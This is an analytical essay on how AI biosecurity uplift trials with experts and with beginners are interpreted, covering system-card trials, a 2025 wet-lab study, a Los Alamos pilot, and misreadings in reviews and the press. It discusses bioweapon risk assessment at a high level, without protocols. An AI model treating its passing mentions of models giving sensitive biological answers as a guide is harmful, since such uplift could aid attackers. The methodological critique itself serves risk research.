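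The transcripts could reasonably be cited as evidence about laypeople too. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the Times that a chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If a model's answers include points that a biosecurity specialist overlooked, a user who doesn't know what to ask might receive them too, which would remove one of the main obstacles novices face. Other people can also copy an expert's prompt, and SFist notes that some of the sensitive answers followed techniques that were already known, so getting those answers may have required no knowledge of biology.

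Relman, however, is a specialist. His questions directed the conversation, and he could tell that the chatbot's additions made sense. A layperson might have asked questions that led to nothing useful and received additions that sounded just as confident.

These demonstrations are better suited to finding faults in a product than to measuring risk. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," Esvelt told the Times, referring to the AI companies. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wants the industry to restrict more biological information to approved users. A company can act on a single dangerous answer without knowing how many people could have obtained it, but someone estimating how much AI raises the chance of an attack by amateurs needs that number.

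### Companies' trials with doctoral biologists

AI companies publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high, on average, as those with only the internet. This ratio is sometimes quoted without the underlying scores. Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668 out of 1, which puts the internet-only group at about 0.34.

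Their protocols also contained an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, any one of which would probably have made a protocol unworkable. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat either a gain of more than twofold or an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. The gain in the trial fell just short of the first threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little because only ten people used the model and 11 were in the control group. If we assume, for illustration, that scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 2.7.

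The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. In an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had two days instead of four, and the reported figures imply a control score of about 0.27. Comparing the Opus 4.5 users with that trial's control group would have given a 2.4-fold gain. Anthropic rightly compared them with controls who also had four days.

The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar trial that is harder to quote correctly. Anthropic lists 33 submissions. Twelve came from biologists using Mythos Preview, ten from biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.6, six from biologists with only the internet, and five from the AI working alone. In one version of the result, 33 participants scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but the main comparison, between Mythos Preview and the internet alone, involved 18 people.

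The two scores are also unconfirmed. They don't appear in the card's text, which reports critical failures instead, so they presumably come from someone's reading of its chart. *Section 2*, hugobowne's online summary of the card, gives the control group's score as 0.27. The chart also includes the earlier Opus 4.5 trial and its separate control group, which may have added to the confusion. A score of 0.64 would be a 1.7-fold gain over 0.37 but a 2.4-fold gain over 0.27.

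Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, but nobody wrote a complete protocol.

Anthropic also gave ten doctoral-level biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The card describes no control group for this trial. Outside experts judged how much the model had improved each plan and whether the plan would work. They found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

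| Model and test | Who used the AI | Comparison | Whom the related safety threshold concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 10 PhD-level experts | 11 experts with the internet only | Moderately resourced state programs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 PhD-level biologists, plus 10 with Opus 4.6 | 6 biologists with the internet only | People with basic technical backgrounds |
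| Claude Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenario | 10 PhD-level biologists | None described | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams |
| GPT-6 Astra, troubleshooting questions | Nobody: the model answered alone | Mostly scores from PhD-level experts | Novices |

The word "expert" covers more than one group in the Mythos Preview card. The biologists in the two trials had no background in biological weapons or defence. A separate panel of more than a dozen specialists also worked with the model, and many of them had such a background or deep knowledge of virology. Anthropic writes that these experts could consistently construct "largely feasible" scenarios. One writer could therefore correctly report that experts with Mythos Preview produced largely feasible plans, and another that biologists with doctorates could not produce a sound one. However, the panel members rated their own plans, while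 outside graders assessed those of the biologists.

### Thresholds about novices, evidence from experts

Companies use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and those decisions are the clearest case of evidence about experts being used to make a judgment about novices.

Anthropic assessed Opus 4.5 against two thresholds. The lower one was for significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one was for help to state programs. The four evaluations listed for the lower threshold tested the model alone. The trial with doctoral experts counted towards the higher threshold, so experts were a fairly sensible choice of participants.

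Anthropic had revised its thresholds by the time of Mythos Preview. The lower one still concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, but it now dealt specifically with their ability to make known weapons. The card lists the virology protocol trial under known biological weapons. This type of trial had therefore moved from a threshold about states to one about people with undergraduate degrees, although the participants were still biologists with doctoral-level training.

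Anthropic also tightened the trial's threshold for notable performance from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold. The change is defensible, since one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, but anyone comparing the two cards could easily miss it.

Anthropic also used the specialist panel's ratings to assess the lower threshold. The panelists scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treated a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign of capability at that threshold, and the median was 2. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview might "save even experts in these domains substantial time".

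A model that is useful to experts is not necessarily more useful to people who know less, though the word "even" implies that it is. A summary may save a virologist a week of reading that they could have done themselves, but someone with an undergraduate degree may be unable to use it. Several members of the panel concluded that the model helped most "where the user knows least", but one warned that this could partly be an illusion, because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field.

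Graders in the scenario trial also saw the model develop users' unworkable ideas without challenging them. Novices would presumably bring it more such ideas. The graders' observation is evidence against relying too much on Relman's experience, since it comes from ten people's plans rather than one specialist's conversations.

Anthropic says it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold, which concerns people with basic backgrounds, and it applied safeguards anyway. The summary by hugobowne replaces that uncertainty with "Threshold Likely Crossed". Its table entry for the protocol trial gives the critical failures but not the participants' qualifications, so a reader could take the trial as proof that the model crossed that threshold.

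Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, without safeguards, its next major model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This warning is more serious than the one about Mythos Preview, but it concerns groups with money and probably expertise, so quoting it as a statement about amateurs would be a mistake.

OpenAI's threshold for a "High" rating in biology is meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases that rating mainly on four sets of troubleshooting questions, which the model answered alone. The scores it had to beat came from experts, including 36 virologists on one test, 19 scientists with doctorates on another and 12 on a third. Astra beat three of the four scores.

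One of those three results depends on how OpenAI treated refusals. On a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. OpenAI then counted the answers the model had withheld for safety reasons as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model that refuses questions, but 90% is an upper limit on what it could have scored without refusing. That figure is an even less reliable guide to what a novice could achieve with the model.

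OpenAI says it expects hands-on laboratory skills to be a main obstacle for novices, so it tests whether a model could help people acquire them. Because OpenAI states this reasoning, readers can judge whether the test results apply to novices. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary, as it did for ChatGPT Agent, and says laboratory studies may change it.

Reports of the rating can leave out the people its definition refers to. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports that both GPT-6.2 models reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry but doesn't mention whom the threshold concerns. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes the rating and adds that results on the tests behind it had fallen slightly. Neither account is wrong, but a reader who sees only "High" may think the rating is a measured result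 rather than a precaution.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* distinguishes between the two groups. It warns that models could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled actors create weapons. It treats the need for access to laboratories and materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

A summary can also omit the participants' training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It names the two firms that supplied the participants but doesn't describe their knowledge of biology, so readers can't tell from it whether the participants were novices or experts.

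No press report or policy statement appears to have presented the 1.97-fold gain, or the results for Mythos Preview, as a finding about novices. The companies' own thresholds are the clearest case of evidence from experts being used to support a conclusion about less skilled people, and the companies give at least some of their reasons for using it that way.

### When experts set an upper limit

A company worried about amateurs still has good reason to run tests with specialists. If specialists can get more out of a model than amateurs can, their trials show the most any user could do with it, and preparing for that also prepares the company for less skilled users.

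Anthropic uses a version of this argument. It reasons that a model can't pass the threshold for people with basic backgrounds unless it can give the sort of guidance available from a typical expert. A model that can give such guidance still might not pass, because the user may be unable to follow it.

Specialists' results set an upper limit on what novices can do, so they are informative about novices only when that limit is low. If the specialists succeed, novices might also succeed or might fail. Esvelt's box set a high limit, which leaves open whether amateurs could succeed.

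Even a low limit leaves room for novices to gain a good deal:

*novices' gain ≤ experts' score with AI − novices' score without AI*

In the Opus 4.5 trial, experts scored 0.67 with AI and 0.34 without it, a gain of 0.33. If novices scored a hypothetical 0.05 without AI and could at most match the experts' 0.67 with it, they could gain up to 0.62, nearly twice the experts' gain. It would therefore be wrong to report the experts' gain as the most that AI could add for anyone.

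Only 12 biologists used Mythos Preview, and none wrote a complete protocol. If the true success rate among such biologists were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹², which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 22%. The trial is good evidence that most such biologists would fail at the task in the time allowed, but it can't rule out that one in five would succeed.

The argument also assumes that experts get the most out of a model, and Anthropic's results cast doubt on that. When Mythos Preview worked alone with extra tools, its five protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by biologists who used it. All five scored at or above the middle of the human group. A person who understood none of the biology could hand in the same document, provided they could set up the system. For written work, the upper limit therefore has to be the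 better of the expert's result and the model's own. The expert's advantage is probably larger in a laboratory, where someone still has to notice when a step has gone wrong.

A test can set the limit too low if it restricts time or resources. The biologists had 16 hours over three days, while a determined amateur could spend months. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines a biological design task that Anthropic uses to compare models with human specialists, and estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. A model that falls short on that task might do better with more resources.

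The trial conditions may also set the limit too high for ordinary users. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its human trials, so participants got fewer refusals than the public would. If they still failed, that is more reassuring about the released product, at least while its safeguards hold. The Times transcripts, by contrast, came from products that people could already use.

Any upper limit also applies only to the model tested. In Anthropic's later comparison, biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 despite having one day less. If this trend continues with newer models, some specialists will eventually write a protocol with no critical failures. Their results could then no longer rule out success by novices, and only testing novices would show directly whether they can succeed.

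## The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners: does no clear effect on novices reassure about anyone else?

Studies of experts do not show what beginners can do with AI in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested beginners and found no significant difference between those who had AI and those who had only the internet. The result surprised many specialists, and people have since used it to judge the danger from amateurs with no science background and even from human-caused outbreaks in general.

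### The beginners and their tasks

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 adults from the Boston area. It excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in growing animal cells, assembling DNA or measuring genetic material. This kept out trained molecular biologists, but not people who had learned their biology from lectures or worked in other kinds of laboratory. Half of the participants came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and 18% from the humanities or other subjects. A table in the same paper gives a lower figure, about 6%, for people outside science and technology, with data missing for another 6%.

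Hong and colleagues describe 81% of the participants as undergraduates, which matches the 124 people without a bachelor's degree. Of those, 22 had only a high school diploma. Another 15 participants had a bachelor's degree and seven had a master's. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, where 100 is the norm. That is higher than roughly five in six people. The typical "novice" in this trial was therefore a bright science student with very little hands-on laboratory experience.

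Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing particles of a harmless virus. Someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need these skills one after another, but the researchers kept the tasks separate and chose materials that were not dangerous even in combination. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

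Of the 153 participants, 77 could use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, so refusals are a much less likely explanation for the result than they were in RAND's exercise.

### Four successes against five

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
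| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing harmless virus particles | 18% | 12% |
| Extra: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three-quarters of the time (p = 0.759). This does not mean there is a 76% probability that AI has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, and a gain of 6.9 points would have doubled the completion rate.

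The trial was unlikely to detect a gain of that size. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished. They calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. For a tripling of the odds, or a rise to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

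Other results tended to favour the AI group. It succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and among people who attended nearly every session, its success rate at that task was significantly higher (80% against 62.5%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the same few people are counted repeatedly.

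After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under the model, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Under the same model, the probability that AI helped at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The top of that range would raise a 6.6% completion rate to about 15%.

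The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on beginners like these using mid-2025 models. A writer who reports that AI "made no difference" overstates the results, even for the trial's own participants.

### Ten employees at Los Alamos

In a smaller trial published two months earlier, the difference in completion rates was in the opposite direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Their three-day task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein.

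None of the ten novices in this trial had any wet-lab experience, which is a stricter definition than the one used in Cambridge. But the paper does not give their jobs or education, so the group could have included a physicist with a doctorate, an office administrator, or both. The researchers recommend that future studies record these details for each participant.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group at least three of those four successes about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the count was four with AI and three without, and laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. An expert also stepped in when participants got stuck, so even the control group's results don't show what a beginner would manage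 alone. The researchers describe the pilot as a feasibility test and say it was too small for statistical significance.

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, calls the participants "real novices", which is true of their bench experience. It also makes clear that five people per group is very few. But it gives only the first-attempt figures and leaves out the expert's help, so a reader could easily picture five amateurs working unaided, three of whom succeeded because they had a chatbot.

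### How the beginners changed in the retelling

Most accounts of the Cambridge trial get the group nearly right. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran it, wrote in its summary that most participants were "STEM Bachelor students", which fits the paper's tables reasonably well. It also gave a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for uplift to "the average novice". The average participant was a science student with an above-average reasoning score, so the range applies to the average novice in the trial, not to the average person who has never worked in a laboratory.

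*From Protocol to Pipette* describes the participants as "153 undergrads", although 22 of them already had degrees. This mistake is probably harmless and may even help, since readers can at least infer from "undergrads" that most participants were students, whereas "novices" could be anyone. A less visible mistake in the same commentary matters more. It presents the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but the figure concerns success at a whole task. Readers will conclude that AI helped people get further through the task without helping more of them finish it.

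Hindustan Times makes the larger change of group by describing participants "with minimal experience in biology". The participants lacked bench experience, but half of them came from biological fields. The paper's wording makes the confusion easy, because it refers to "novice-level biology experience" when the survey behind that phrase asked about five laboratory techniques. The newspaper also calls this the first randomised trial of its kind in a wet lab, which overlooks the Los Alamos pilot.

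In the same article, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. But by the paper's figures, only between nine and about 28 participants came from outside science, too few to measure an effect on them separately.

Torres's inference is still fair if it is about how many such people would succeed. Science students with AI rarely finished, and people who have never studied science would probably finish less often. The comparison is imperfect because the trial's rules stopped participants from studying at home, asking anyone for help or continuing after eight weeks, and a determined outsider could do all three. That outsider would also have to find and equip a laboratory, which the trial provided to participants. We can't tell from the trial whether AI adds much for people without a science background.

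### The part of the result that is not reassuring

Luca Righetti, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all. Five of the nine who completed the core tasks worked without AI, so his warning is about what beginners can do with the internet and a good laboratory, whether or not AI helps them.

Some people took the trial as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on that, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the control group learned to keep human cells alive to the required standard with no teacher and no AI, and Hong and colleagues note that many people expected this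 task to depend on learning from a mentor. But more than four-fifths of each group failed the two harder core tasks, which fits the view that tacit knowledge matters.

### Beginners working together

Participants worked alone, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Groups of amateurs are a different target population, but the published counts allow a rough estimate for them.

Take four people from the AI group who work separately and then share their results, so that the team needs only one member to succeed at each task. Of the 77 people with AI, 12 succeeded at assembling DNA, 14 at producing virus particles and four at both. That leaves 65 who failed at the first task, 63 who failed at the second and 55 who failed at both. Cell growing drops out of the sum because participants had to succeed at it before they could attempt to produce virus particles. The chance that the team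 covers both tasks is then:

*1 − (65/77)⁴ − (63/77)⁴ + (55/77)⁴ ≈ 0.30*

The same calculation for the control group gives 0.29. A team of four beginners would complete the tasks nearly six times as often as one beginner, and AI would still make almost no difference. These figures are based on only a few successes, and members of a real team would also teach and correct one another. But "about 5%" is the success rate for individuals, and it is probably much too low for a group of amateurs.

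### Would AI then do little for experts?

None of these accounts claims that experts would gain nothing because the trial found no clear benefit for beginners. In Hindustan Times, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests instead that people with advanced biology degrees might have a better chance of uplift. The inference from beginners to experts is still appealing, because beginners have the most to learn. If a model that can explain every step does not help more of them finish, it seems unlikely to do much for people who already know the steps.

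This reasoning assumes that both groups can use what the model offers. In the formula introduced for OpenAI's study, *gain = K × (1 − p) × u*, experts may gain little because they already have the information (*p* close to 1). For novices, the more likely problem is that they can use little of it (*u* close to 0). In an invented example where the model's information is worth 4 points (*K* = 4), a beginner with *p* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.1 gains 0.36 points, while an expert with *p* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.9 gains 1.44, despite having less to learn.

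Hong and colleagues favour the explanation that experts can judge and use answers that beginners cannot. They say this may be why their result differs from demonstrations in which AI helped trained researchers work faster. If they are right, their trial is a reason to expect more uplift for experts, so anyone who cites it as reassurance about experts has to reject their explanation.

The participants' behaviour fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while the control group increasingly believed that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's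 help can't tell when its advice is bad.

The trial directly tested whether experience changes the effect of AI for only one task, growing cells. It found no significant interaction, though the estimate leaned towards AI helping the less experienced participants more. This is weak evidence that experts would gain even less, because the confidence interval includes sizeable effects in both directions and everyone in the trial had close to no experience. The average score on the survey of laboratory techniques was about 5 out of 30. Differences between people with no bench experience and people with a few days of it are a poor guide to how AI would affect someone who has worked in a laboratory for years.

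The tasks are also unsuitable for testing experts. Most trained molecular biologists could grow cells and assemble DNA without help, so a trial that set them these tasks would find almost no gain in completion, however useful the model was. AI would help them, if at all, by saving time or by getting them through harder projects in unfamiliar areas. In Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates wrote much better, though still flawed, plans for a difficult procedure when they had access to a model.

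The beginners' result suggests a minimum success rate for experts. About 5% of the beginners finished, and experts with AI should do at least as well as beginners with AI. The experts' rate could still be almost anything from 5% up, including a rate high enough to worry about.

### Which group to watch first

Some people who worry about catastrophic attacks think novices are the wrong group to study. They argue that people who already know a field can use a new model's abilities first, so by the time beginners can complete this sort of laboratory work with AI, people with partial training will have spent months or years using similar models to get past their own obstacles. If so, a company that strengthens its safeguards only when novices show uplift would act late.

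Two past cases give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators attributed the bacteria-laced letters that killed five people in 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts, as in the earlier comparison of virologists with AI users. With 300 million Americans and 200,000 people with biology doctorates, experts would have to succeed 1,500 times as often as novices to pose an equal threat. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so this is possible only if fewer than about one novice in 1,500 would succeed.

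The trial's 5% is the wrong figure to compare with that level, even though it is far higher, because it covers three separate exercises in a stocked laboratory. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, work with something dangerous and release it. Nobody has measured how often novices would complete all of those steps, and one in 1,500 is not obviously too low. The calculation also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to have murderous intent, which is a guess.

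The argument that AI helps experts before it helps beginners seems plausible for work that depends on judgment, and it is a good reason not to treat a null result in beginners as reassurance about everyone else. But it is not evidence that experts are gaining much. Finding that out would take a trial with experts, who are hard to test as a group because people with three years of practice and people with 20 can both count as experts. One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, so that each person serves as their own control.

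### One threat model and many conclusions

Writing for METR, Righetti says the trial directly tested only one threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how), that of a novice using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Studies of other cases, such as teams of experts designing something new, would be much harder to run, and Righetti wants researchers to begin piloting them now.

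In a footnote, Righetti adds that the trial is still informative about many threat models, especially because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together across subjects. If models that do well in virology also do well in chemistry, then a result about beginners in one subject is some guide to beginners in another. But this correlation is between models' scores, so it is not evidence about how the gain from using AI changes when the user is an expert instead of a beginner.

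*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the trial's result with forecasts from 77 people: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the result was public, the median respondent expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The virologists' median forecasts, 30% and 40%, were furthest from the actual results, perhaps because people who know the work well have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

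Survey respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

"Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, whoever is responsible. A trial of students growing cells led some forecasters to lower their estimate of a danger that could also come from a state, a trained scientist or a careless technician. A forecaster who moved from 0.3% to 0.2% by changing only the risk from beginners with AI must have put that risk at 0.1 percentage points or more before the trial, at least a third of the total. Someone who believes that most of the danger comes from experts and accidents can't justify so large a change this way, though they might if they concluded that AI is less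 useful in laboratories generally.

The fall in the median is also easy to overstate. Of the 65 people, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had seen one another's earlier forecasts as well as the trial's result, so the trial may not account for the whole change. The question asked them to generalize from beginners to everyone, and they did so knowingly, so this is a judgment and not citation drift. It would become drift if a later writer reported that the trial had cut the risk of a pandemic by a third.

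Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the control group. With that result, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. So the forecasters thought a fivefold gain for beginners would roughly double the overall risk, which suggests that they saw novices as an important part of the danger but far from all of it.

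### Why the beginners failed, and what newer models change

How far the result extends depends on why AI helped so little. If the obstacle was manual skill, better chatbots might not help beginners much, and the finding would have little relevance to experts, who already have that skill. If the obstacle was bad advice, a better model could fix that within months.

Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and found a good deal of bad advice. They looked at an early part of the DNA task, where participants had to work out on a computer which pieces and which method to use. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI had requested the correct materials. But many had requested several pieces at once and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked.

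Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have chosen the correct materials and 41% of the 29 who really had. The hands-on work therefore looks like less of a barrier than it first did. The 41% may still overstate how well beginners in general would do, because people who choose correctly are probably also more able or careful at the bench. These counts don't show that AI misled people more often than the internet did, since Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates. They do show that a better model could have helped people choose materials, which these models did not.

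Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with more advanced models could find greater uplift, because models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes they found. METR notes that developers released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial. Participants received GPT-5 only on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. A 2026 article or policy paper that applies the result to "AI" in the present tense is describing models from more than a year ago.

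Torres's group had scheduled a follow-up laboratory trial for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November, mentions that Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, is in the early stages of its own wet-lab trials. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, and puts the cost of the 2025 one at $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one leading biology benchmark. Repeating the trial with students would update the finding about beginners. Active Site also sees room to test people at other skill levels, such as PhD students. That would measure how the result differs between beginners and trained biologists, which readers of the 2025 trial currently have to guess.

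## How reviews and summaries change the group a finding is about

A policymaker who is short of time will probably read a review of the uplift trials instead of the trials themselves. A review has to reduce each study to a line or two, which can easily leave out who the participants were. Despite a real effort to include this, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026 misidentifies the group that several findings are about.

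### A table sorted by participants

The author searched for studies that compared people using AI with people without it, and arranged the results in a table. The table has separate rows for novices, people with some experience and experts, and separate columns for laboratory work and written tasks. Few summaries separate results this way. Peppin and colleagues, for instance, pooled OpenAI's experts and students. The layout also makes it easy to see that both laboratory trials in the table tested novices. The author found none with more experienced people.

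The table has 11 entries, described in the text as 11 trials, but there are only nine trials because RAND's planning exercise and OpenAI's study each appear twice. Listing OpenAI's study twice is reasonable, since the company randomised experts and students separately. The review lists RAND's exercise once as a null result for people with some experience and again as a null result for novices. The second entry is wrong. Mouton and colleagues, who ran the exercise, had no control group without biology experience, so they did not measure uplift for novices.

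The table has only three results for novices on written tasks, so correcting this entry changes what it shows about them. Without RAND's result, the remaining two are from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark study and a small Anthropic trial. Both favour AI, though the Anthropic result was not significant.

Several other statements in the review also differ from the originals:

| The review | The original study | Effect on a reader |
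|---|---|---|
| RAND tested experts, students and novices | The main comparison involved 36 researchers in mixed teams | Suggests results for each skill level |
| RAND's LLM A slightly lowered scores and LLM B slightly raised them | Main teams averaged 3.52 with the internet, 3.64 with LLM A and 2.96 with LLM B | Swaps the two models |
| OpenAI gave participants a research-only model | Only the experts had it | Makes the two groups look comparable |
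| Anthropic's Mythos Preview protocol trial had 33 participants | It had 28 biologists, and the AI produced the other five submissions alone | Makes the trial look larger |
| No group completed the core laboratory tasks | Nine of 153 beginners did | Makes beginners look less capable |
| AI significantly improved cell growing | This holds for the 128 people who met an attendance rule, but not for all 153 | Makes AI look more clearly useful |

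The mistake about OpenAI's study does the most damage to the review's argument. The author concludes that experts gain more from AI than moderately experienced people do, and the only figures given for this are OpenAI's. A reader who knows that the students' model often refused to answer will trust that comparison much less. The author says the search covered every major model's system card, but the review omits the GPT-4o card, in which experts and novices had access to the same models.

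"No group" may have meant that neither half of the laboratory trial succeeded as a whole. But participants worked alone, and most readers will take the phrase to mean that everyone failed. The review also concludes that any uplift for novices in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous, then notes that both trials were too small to reach significance. This undermines the conclusion, because the larger trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

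Some of these errors make the findings seem more alarming and others make them seem more reassuring, which suggests haste more than an agenda. Most of the figures in the review are correct.

### One student, two categories

Sorting studies by their participants helps only if the categories mean the same thing throughout. In this review, a biology student could count as having "some experience" in OpenAI's study, which measured experience by university courses, but as a novice in the laboratory trial, which measured it by hands-on practice.

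The review's line between "some experience" and expert is no clearer. It puts graduate-trained biologists in the "some experience" group, where the questions they answered were on a subject new to them. It counts Anthropic's doctoral biologists as experts, although they had no background in biological weapons.

The unclear categories affect the author's recommendations. As a first step, the review proposes repeating the laboratory trial with newer models and with experienced participants "such as biology undergraduates". In the original trial, though, 81% of participants were undergraduates and 50% came from biological fields, so at least three in ten were both. The author may have meant students who already had laboratory experience, but a funder who followed the recommendation literally could pay to test people much like the original participants.

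The summary at the top also says, presumably as a joke, that novices' laboratory gains were modest partly because the novices were dumb. But the participants in the larger trial scored well above average on a reasoning test.

The post still contains these errors. It has no correction note and no comments like those that improved Lizka's post about the RAND study.

### Everyone randomised, or only those who stayed

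The claim about growing cells is the hardest of these to judge, because Hong and colleagues analysed the trial in two ways. Their main analysis counted all 153 people in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they kept coming. A supporting analysis included only the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. A committee that did not know who had AI decided who qualified.

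Researchers usually prefer to count everyone assigned to each group, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start, and people may then leave for reasons related to the treatment. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI has no effect and 40 of 100 people in each group would succeed. In the AI group, bad advice from the chatbot discourages 20 people who would have failed anyway, and they leave. Counting everyone gives 40% in both groups. Counting only those who stayed gives 40 out of 80, or 50%, in the AI group and 40% in the other, so AI seems to have helped.

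The published figures allow a check on whether something like this happened. Subtracting one analysis from the other gives the results for people who missed the attendance requirement:

| Cell growing | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
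| Did not meet it | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | −1.3 points | Not reported |

Almost equal numbers dropped out of each group, including two people in each who had already succeeded. These numbers show no sign of the distortion in the invented example, though people in the two groups could still have left for different reasons. The AI group had 11 more successes than the control group in both analyses. The second analysis leaves out 21 people who failed, so the same difference of 11 is a larger share of the people counted.

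The two p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but they represent nearly the same evidence. For both, Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, chosen in advance, which check only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which is more common in medicine, would double the attendance-based figure to about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also tested four separate tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, because they considered each a distinct skill.

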